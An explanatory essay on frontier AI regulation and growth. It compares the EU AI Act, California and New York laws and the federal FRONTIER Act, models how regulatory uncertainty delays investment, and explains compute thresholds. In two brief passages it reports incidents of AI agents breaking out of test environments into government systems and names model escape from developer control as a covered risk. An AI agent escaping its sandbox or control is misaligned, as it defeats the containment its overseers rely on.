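# Regulating the most powerful AI models without stifling growth: certainty and its costs in frontier AI law

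## Frontier models, the laws written for them, and the objection from growth

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question, depending on what its users ask and what other companies build on it. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 would look ordinary now. Each law on frontier models has to set its own definition of which models count.

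Governments began seriously debating frontier AI laws in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI was calling for powerful models to be licensed, EU legislators were hurrying to fit generative AI into their draft AI Act, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. By 2025 priorities had changed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the second Trump administration set about removing rules it thought would slow American companies down, while international summits moved on from safety to investment and adoption. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted release to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration briefly considered government review of such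 models before release, but the order it issued in June made that review voluntary.

Only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to train a frontier model, and CSIS found largely the same ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them) lobbying on every framework it studied. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation went into notable models, listed three in the range that American laws cover (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more in the range that the EU treats as most risky. The top three all date from 2025, so the list is probably out of date and the true number is likely to be higher, though still small.

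### Why legislators single out the model

Most technology law applies to a product and its use. A medical device regulator looks at a diagnostic tool, and an employment regulator looks at software that screens job applicants. Both tools may run on the same frontier model, along with thousands of others, and the companies selling them usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or fix its faults. A rule for the developer affects all of these products at once. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts from the difference between conventional tools, which perform specific tasks, and frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, some of them not yet discovered.

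Product law also applies too late to address some of the dangers. Someone can steal a model before it is sold, and a developer can use one internally for months before release. The committee points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, and those agents were not faulty products in any ordinary sense.

The current American laws deal with catastrophes, which they generally define as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They cover specific causes: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control, or escaping its developer's control. EU law uses the term "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. This includes most of the American list,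 along with harms to society such as mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Product law is still needed. A biased hiring tool remains a problem for whoever sells or uses it, and frontier laws mostly don't cover it.

### Training compute and safety frameworks

Legislators need a way to identify a frontier model before it causes harm, and preferably before it exists. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The same abbreviation can also mean operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but the laws count total operations. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for the EU's heavier duties and 10^26 FLOP in most American texts.

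A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would take a little under four months. No developer would do this much computation by accident, and a developer can work out the total before the training run begins. Compute therefore appeals to lawmakers who want companies to know whether a law applies to them. But compute doesn't measure danger, which depends on what a model can do, and a small model can be dangerous if its makers train it cleverly.

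A frontier AI law usually requires the developers it covers to write a safety framework, which describes the severe risks they test for, the limits they set and the safeguards they apply. Developers first adopted these frameworks voluntarily. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and Anthropic later proposed a version for legislators to adopt. CSIS found the same core in all nine texts it compared. The developer writes a framework, publishes it (often with parts blacked out), assesses the model's risks and takes measures to reduce them. The texts are not independent, because much the same companies, academics and campaigners advised on most of them. But the shared core does mean that the largest developers already do, at least on paper, much of what the laws require.

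### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Central demand on developers | History | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Enacted June 2024; model duties began August 2025 | In force; the European Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Prevent severe harm, and be able to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Dead |
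| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus audits by outsiders | Became law in July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
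| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published framework and audits, with licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Introduced 23 July 2026 | A bill in House committee; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| United Kingdom | None in statute; developers let AISI test models by agreement | No AI bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 | No frontier AI law; the business secretary rejected one on 6 December |

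AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with a strong reputation for testing and no regulatory powers.

CSIS reads the American record as a series of experiments in which the heaviest proposals failed and the modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. California fits that reading well. Illinois fits it less well, because its legislators kept an audit duty that had been dropped from the bills in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act fits it even less. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, one of the bill's backers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE includes a similar power. But the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no movement since it was referred to committee on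 the day it was introduced. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard could follow without ending the patchwork of state rules.

The British entry also needs a qualification, because Britain could gain powers over frontier models without passing a dedicated AI law. In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

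### Two claims about growth

The case against these laws is partly about money. Developers have to pay for tests, lawyers, record-keeping and perhaps auditors, which leaves less for research. Delay may matter more. If a model stays at the frontier for only a few months, a review that holds up its release for several weeks takes a good share of the period in which it earns most. A developer that finds one country's rules burdensome can also launch elsewhere first, or not launch in that country at all. American opponents of regulation add that delay at home helps China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove red tape, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

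For a country with few frontier developers of its own, the biggest worry is losing access to frontier models. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that legislating would be a problem if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The argument is serious, and even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, accepts that firms in the United States and China make most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether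 Reynolds or Byrne is right depends on how much a developer would give up to avoid British rules.

The opposite claim is that clear law helps growth, partly by giving customers confidence in AI. The committee argues that hospitals, banks and government departments will hold back from AI they do not trust, and so the country will miss much of the gain. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The same calculation with the low estimate of 0.4 points gives roughly £120 billion. Both figures estimate what AI might be worth, not the effect of a law. The claim still needs evidence that legislation increases trust and that trust increases adoption.

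The other part concerns developers, who want to know before they spend billions on data centres and training what the rules will be when the model is ready, and would rather meet one set of rules than several. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, presents it as a way to give developers clear rules and spare them a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. A developer's request for a law counts against the idea that every such law drives developers away, but it doesn't prove that the law would be cheap or good. A company that faces separate statutes in California, New York and Illinois might accept considerable drawbacks to get a single federal one.

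The FRONTIER Act's supporters also concede part of the objection. In a statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte, the Republican congressman Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" and leaving smaller innovators free of federal red tape, which he assumes would hurt them.

In much of the debate, the two sides are counting different costs. Opponents of a law tend to focus on the cost of complying with it, while supporters focus on the cost to companies of not knowing the rules. Both costs are real, and a law can raise one while lowering the other.

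### Four questions of certainty

Regulatory certainty is how well a company can predict the law it will have to follow. Splitting this into four questions helps because a law may be precise about one and leave another unresolved. The FRONTIER Act is a convenient example because the Office of Representative Trahan describes its mechanisms in some detail.

The bill would oblige large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements that have not yet been written, and a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write them. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check safety practices. It would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining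 risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because there is no agreed method for weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of disaster.

The bill does much better at specifying whom it applies to. It sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI, all of which a company can find in its own records. The official could raise the thresholds by rule, but the bill gives no power to lower them. A company below the thresholds could therefore become covered by growing or through a new Act of Congress, but not because the Commerce Department changed its policy.

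The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, but a company can't tell from this how much it might owe, because somebody still has to decide what counts as one violation. The federal Attorney General could bring a case, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in, though nobody can say yet how many would. The emergency power has clearer limits. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger.

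The federal bill would preempt state law, meaning that states could not impose their own duties on the same subjects. The laws it would displace include SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A developer now preparing for New York's law to start in January therefore cannot be sure how long that work will be useful. Companies face similar uncertainty in Europe, though federalism is not the cause. In May 2026 EU legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, less than three months before the start date companies had been working towards, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

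Compliance burden, as distinct from uncertainty, is the money, time and forgone activity required to obey a known rule. A developer can budget for the annual audit in Illinois. If it cannot tell what an auditor will treat as a failure, that uncertainty would remain even if the audit were free. Reducing uncertainty can increase the burden, and the reverse. A regulator that publishes a list of forty compulsory tests makes the law more predictable but more expensive to follow. A one-line duty to take reasonable care may cost very little in an ordinary year but leave a company guessing what it requires until a court rules on it.

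Having no frontier law avoids that burden, but it does not make the future predictable. On 12 June 2026, when the US had no federal frontier statute, its government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

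## Why uncertainty about a rule can deter investment more than the rule itself

A company that does not know what a law will require can often find out by waiting. If it could not recover its money after investing, waiting may be sensible even when the project looks profitable. An undecided rule can therefore delay a project that the company would have started at once under a settled rule, even a fairly strict one. Economists developed this reasoning decades before anyone drafted a frontier AI law, while trying to explain why business investment swings so sharply from year to year.

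### The value of waiting

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980; journal version 1983) assumes that investment is irreversible, as when a firm builds a machine tool that has little value for any other purpose. He also assumes that information keeps arriving, so a firm can learn more about a project by waiting. Under these assumptions, the firm should invest only if delay would cost more than it is expected to save. The expected saving is the probability that waiting would reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

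Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a project, such as a data centre or a medical service built on a frontier model. The project would return 130 under a light rule and 80 under a strict one. The firm thinks the two rules are equally likely and will learn in a year which one applies. It cannot recover the 100 once the money is spent. Returns are valued as of the day the firm invests, and the firm discounts a year's delay at 10%.

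Suppose a firm can invest 100 now or wait a year to learn whether a rule will be light or strict, with even odds of each. The investment gains 30 under the light rule and loses 20 under the strict one, so investing now gains 5 on average. If the firm waits, it can invest only if the rule is light. An even chance of gaining 30 is worth 15 in a year, or 13.6 today at a 10% discount rate, so the firm does better by waiting. Delay costs it 1.4 in discounting but avoids an even chance of losing 20. Even a firm that doesn't mind risk would wait.

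Now suppose the government adopts a rule today that leaves the firm a guaranteed return of 103. This is stricter than the two possible rules were on average, since their average return was 105. But the firm would learn nothing by waiting, and a gain of 3 today is worth more than the same gain next year, so it invests now.

| Return on an investment of 100 | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting a year | What the firm does |
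|---|---|---|---|
| 130 or 80, at even odds | 5 | 13.6 | Waits |
| 103 for certain | 3 | 2.7 | Invests now |
| 300 or 80, at even odds | 90 | 90.9 | Waits |
| 130 or 98, at even odds | 14 | 13.6 | Invests now |
| 80 for certain | –20 | 0 | Never invests |

Raising the return under the light rule makes little difference to whether the firm waits. If that return were 300, the project would be very profitable on average, but the firm would still wait, because it could earn nearly all of that profit next year without risking the loss. Raising the return under the strict rule from 80 to 98 would lead it to invest now. Bernanke proved more generally that, for a given cost of delay, only the possible bad news affects the choice between investing and waiting. A government that wants early investment therefore does more by limiting how strict a rule could become than by hinting that it might be very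 light. The FRONTIER Act would set such a limit in one respect, since the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later. This value can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) ran simulations in which, on reasonable assumptions, a firm did best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) add that waiting brings better but never complete information. This is true of law, where a statute settles some questions, official guidance settles more, and the first court cases settle others, so a cautious firm can find a reason to wait at each stage.

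The firm in the example might not welcome a settled rule. Its position is worth 13.6 while it waits, but only 3 under a certain return of 103. It would prefer certainty only if the settled return were above 113.6. A company can therefore complain sincerely that uncertainty is delaying its plans and still lobby against a clear, moderately strict law that would end the uncertainty. In this example, certainty benefits those who want the project built soon.

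### Developers in a race and slower adopters

The example assumes that the opportunity will still be there in a year. If a rival takes customers in the meantime, the firm loses part of the 13.6. If it would lose more than about 63% by waiting, less than 5 would remain, and it does better to invest immediately despite the uncertainty about the rule. The exact percentage depends on the invented figures, but any project has such a threshold.

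In their main business, frontier developers probably lose more by waiting for legal certainty than they gain. A model stays at the frontier for only a few months, so a developer that paused training for a year to see what a legislature did would fall far behind. Legal uncertainty is therefore unlikely to stop the race, but a firm that invests at once still risks a loss that it could have avoided by waiting. If every developer waited, none would lose its place, but each would gain by going ahead while the others held back.

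Developers lose much less by delaying some decisions than others. A company that delays its launch in one medium-sized country loses some months of revenue there but keeps its position everywhere else. Delaying the choice of a data centre site also costs little, at least while other sites are available. So in a country without its own frontier developers, an unsettled law is more likely to affect when models are released there than whether anyone builds them.

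Few hospitals, insurers or manufacturers would lose their market by adopting an AI system next year instead of this year, so they keep most of the value of waiting. They can also run a small trial first. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, pilot it or wait. The pilot earns no operating profit, but the firm learns how to prepare its data, train its staff and check the system's output. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that learning exceeds the pilot's cost.

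Suppose the firm in this example could run a pilot that costs 2 and would raise the project's eventual return by 10 under either rule. The firm would then gain 40 under the light rule and would still stay out under the strict one, where the return would be only 90. The pilot is worth 16.2 after its cost, more than either waiting or investing immediately. Uncertainty can thus increase the number of companies trying AI while holding back full deployment, and a survey that measures only whether companies use AI might miss the hesitation.

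Tewari works at a venture capital firm and leaves competition out of the model. More importantly, the model deals with uncertainty about technology rather than law. If an installed system can capture only a small part of later improvements, a firm that expects faster progress may be more inclined to wait, even as AI becomes more valuable to it. Bernanke ended the 1980 paper with a similar question about whether to buy current computers or wait for better, cheaper ones. A hospital with perfectly clear legal duties might still put off a purchase because next year's models will be better, and it would be wrong to blame all of its delay on the law. A system that lets the hospital swap one model for another would help with both kinds of uncertainty, since less of its spending would be irreversible.

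Whether a firm waits also depends on how soon the answer will come. Suppose each year of delay reduces the firm's expected gain, initially 15, by 40%. It would wait two years for a decision, when 5.4 would be left, but not three, when only 3.2 would be. In the limiting case, Bernanke argues, uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision to invest. A bill due for a vote in the spring can therefore delay more projects than a vague worry about what legislators might do in the 2030s.

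### Rules and standards

Governments can create uncertainty by leaving a law unfinished, but a law's wording can also keep it uncertain for years after it passes. Lawyers distinguish between rules, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, and standards. A rule settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard leaves some of that to whoever later judges the conduct. Take the protection of a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them has the model. "Keep the model's weights on machines with no connection to the internet" is a rule, while "Protect the weights adequately" is a standard.

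*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because a company has to pay for advice on what the words mean for its plans, and a court or regulator has to work out afterwards what they required. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how complicated the law is. A rule can fit on one line, and a two-hundred-page statute can consist largely of standards, so a statute's length does not make it predictable.

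The legislature pays to write a law once, while companies and regulators pay each time they apply it. Imagine a rule that costs $10 million to research and write and $10,000 to apply to each new model, and a standard that costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100 models. Speed limits easily justify the cost of writing them because millions of people drive every day. But only a handful of developers and systems can be at the frontier at any one time, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out. If those developers released twenty models a year in total, the rule would take five years to recover its extra upfront cost, and many of the tests it prescribed would be out of date by then.

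On cost alone, this favours standards for frontier AI. The argument for rules is stronger once the harm from misreading a standard is counted. Kaplow observes that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act. A developer that misreads "adequately" may have its weights stolen, and a judge who explains the word two years later cannot get them back. But rules can also catch harmless conduct that happens to fit their wording and miss dangerous conduct that doesn't, and a developer that has met every listed requirement may see no need to look for other risks.

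The two kinds of law also affect the timing of investment differently. A promised rule gives companies a date to wait for, but a standard already in force may not, because its meaning becomes clear only when a regulator or court applies it to someone. A company might wait for a competitor to become the test case, but in a fast-moving market it would lose business by waiting. So an existing vague law may delay investment less than a precise one that is still being written, though it still does harm through legal fees, excessive caution and occasional unpleasant surprises.

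Many laws combine broad duties with specific requirements. *From Principles to Rules* discusses how specific requirements should be in legislation, regulation, and voluntary technical standards, which can be as precise as rules. A legislature can enact a broad duty and leave a regulator to fill in the details as knowledge improves. Until the regulator does so, however, companies know that the details are coming and roughly when, which gives them the strongest reason to delay investing. The FRONTIER Act would create a short period of this kind by giving a Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements.

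### Acting before the risks are known

A government can stop firms from waiting by committing early, but it then has less freedom to respond to what it learns. Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, work through this tradeoff in a model of subsidies. A government wants a firm to invest promptly but does not yet know whether public money will be cheap or expensive. Ideally it would promise the firm 8 if money turns out to be cheap and nothing if it turns out to be expensive, at an expected cost of 4. But if the firm can still collect the subsidy after investing late, it will wait to find out. To get investment now, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one.

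The average subsidy is 4 and the firm's expected profit is zero in both cases. The government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5 because it now pays out even when money is expensive, and the extra 1.5 only keeps the firm from waiting. The same trade-off applies to AI law, although the model doesn't include AI or safety. Over time, a government regulating AI mainly learns how dangerous AI models are, and a rule that companies can rely on whatever happens has to stay the same even if the danger turns out to be greater or smaller than expected.

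David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader version of the problem in 1980, in a statement quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Companies have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and people with a stake in the technology resist interference. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, works in ways outsiders cannot inspect, and spreads across many industries at once.

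This is in tension with the economics of waiting. Early certainty is attractive because it brings investment forward, but investment already made is much of what makes later control difficult. A firm that spent 100 because it expected the law to let it earn back 103 will fight any amendment that would cut the return to 80, so a government that attracts investment with a clear early law also creates opposition to changing it.

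Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency, and governments have often overcome it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that predates today's frontier models, surveys about forty years of experience, mainly with environmental and safety risks. Most of the successes involved familiar kinds of harm, even if the technology was new. A new type of factory, for example, may emit a well-understood pollutant. Even then, regulation often came late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they regulated exhaust fumes, but then largely caught up. Civil aviation and nuclear power had less predictable risks, but these were concentrated in a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, run by competent organisations that accepted strict and overlapping safeguards. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material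 spliced together from different organisms) while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules.

Frontier AI shares one of aviation's advantages, since a few technically skilled companies do most of the work. Unlike frontier AI, aviation also gave regulators long experience with similar products to learn from, and few people in the industry disputed the need for strict safety controls. The article puts AI among the hard cases, which it calls weakly defined technologies, because the term covers so many activities that a law covering all of AI is likely to regulate the wrong ones. A law confined to frontier models partly solves this problem because its subject is much narrower and better defined.

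Collingridge advised keeping mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list several ways to do this, including keeping alternative technologies available and managing how deeply any one becomes entrenched. A system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. The frontier AI industry looks much more like the second kind.

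### When certainty does not help

Settling a rule brings investment forward only if the investment is still profitable under it. A ban, for instance, gives companies complete certainty but prevents the investment. In the example, if the return is certain to be 80, the firm never invests, whereas under uncertainty it had an even chance of investing a year late. "Businesses want certainty" is therefore an incomplete argument for any particular law, and anyone making it also has to show that businesses could operate profitably under that law.

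The example also counts only the firm's money. Suppose the project would impose expected damage of 40 on other people. That would exceed the firm's gain of 30 even under the light rule, and a law that got the project built sooner would do harm sooner. Whether a frontier AI law should encourage a given investment depends on the risks the law is meant to control, which the option value of waiting does not measure.

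The certain return of 103 also depends on the law lasting. If the firm saw even a 2% chance that legislators would replace the law within the year with one that cut the return to 80, it would go back to waiting. Under a more generous law, with a return of 115, it would still invest at a chance of about 6%. So the stricter the law, the more confident companies must be that it will last before they invest. Choi and colleagues assume a government that can bind itself, but elected legislatures generally can't bind their successors. A narrow majority is therefore a weak basis for a demanding law meant to provide certainty.

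Firms also face uncertainty when there is no statute, because governments can use older powers, as the United States did with its export directive of June 2026. Someone injured by a product can also sue for negligence without any new legislation, and the judge will apply a standard to decisions the company made years earlier. Suppose the firm in the example has no AI law to obey and expects a return of 130, but sees some chance that the government will intervene in the coming year and cut the return to 80. If the firm puts that chance above about 12%, it will wait.

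That result depends on the firm expecting to learn by the end of the year whether the government will step in. If the government could step in at any time, with no end date, the firm would learn little by waiting and would treat the risk as a permanent reduction in its expected return. A 12% chance of intervention lowers the expected return from 130 to 124, which still easily justifies investing. An open-ended power may therefore delay less investment than a bill that companies expect to pass or fail within months.

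## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A company has to know whether a frontier AI law applies to it before it can work out what the law will cost. Most of these laws start with a compute threshold, but they differ in how high the threshold is, what counts towards it and which other criteria apply.

### Estimating training compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs each token forward through the model to make a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Going forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and going backward takes about four. This gives a simple estimate:

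Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That is almost four times the EU's threshold for its heavier duties but well under half the usual American threshold. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California's current law does not count it as a frontier model.

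The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Developers may use either if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The formula overstates training compute if it counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting all its parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

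It is harder to say what counts as training. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the compute used to generate this synthetic data should count, and how to treat training techniques that a developer tries and abandons. Eleven days later, the Commission said that compute used to generate synthetic data counts, even if the developer discards the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It said that compute used for failed experiments and safety tests does not count.

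Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that each state might answer such questions differently and that the answers would go out of date, not that the questions were unanswerable. One of the Commission's answers may go out of date quite soon, because it leaves out compute used for research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and developers are trying hard to automate that research.

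### The EU test

The EU's test has two levels. The first covers every general-purpose model, and the provider's main duties are to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

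The draft guidelines set this line at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research projects that the Act was not meant to cover. The line is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the Act's definition, while an unusually versatile model below the line falls inside it.

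A Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether their models are covered. That is probably true for most companies, though a model's size is not a reliable guide. In the Commission's anonymous examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters is below it.

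The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these capabilities before the model exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing resources well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The deadline can therefore pass before the model has been trained. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it worked it out.

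In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores showing that the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission regards them as managing a systemic risk that the model still has. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

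A provider slightly above the 10^25 line should have a better case under this route each year, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, while the line stays where it is unless the Commission changes it. But the Commission must still agree, and when the provider plans the model, it can't be sure of that.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

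The EU could use designation to cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. Designation is also the part of the test that a company can't check against its own records. A developer that stays below 10^25 can reasonably expect lighter duties, but they aren't guaranteed. The power probably delays little investment because it is open-ended.

A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Most of them fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of data, often for a particular task. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion tokens of further training. A hospital group that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 1/5,200 of that compute.

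The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. A company that does reach that threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the heavier duties and must itself notify the Commission. If it doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knew the figure could use up to 10^26 FLOP, while one who couldn't even estimate it would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-thirtieth as much.

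Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

### California's tests

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that legislators added the cost condition later because critics expected that, as computing got cheaper, the FLOP threshold alone would cover far more than frontier models.

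Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, and the bill would have covered the model. If the rent fell to $1, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered it. The effective threshold would have risen to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations without any amendment. The cost test kept the bill aimed at well-funded developers, but it made coverage depend on the market price of computing at the start of training, which a developer would have had to assess for itself.

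Under California's bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that compute threshold is almost the same as the EU's, which is one-third of the original's training compute. The gap widens for larger models because California's threshold was fixed. For xAI's Grok 3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the EU's threshold is about 1.5 × 10^26, five times California's.

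SB 53, which California adopted a year later, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the cost condition. A company that has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a frontier developer and has some duties. It has all of them only if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. There is no separate tier for fine-tuning, but the compute a developer later uses to fine-tune a model counts towards the 10^26.

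Revenue is easy to look up, and using it avoids having to estimate the price of computing, but it is a poor guide to risk. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors could train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and it would escape the fuller duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI searched developers' releases and public leaderboards for models above 10^25 FLOP. Its table, which stops in mid-2025, lists 33 such models from twelve developers, and 22 more that were probably below that level but might not be. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. Epoch's list of May 2026 has only about eighteen models above 10^25, most likely because its scope is narrower, so the 2025 count is a better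 guide to how many models exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold.

| Line | Law | Models identified above it | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | At least 324 in May 2025 | Above |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 33 in mid-2025, with 22 uncertain | Above |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE | 2 in mid-2025; 3 in May 2026 | Below |

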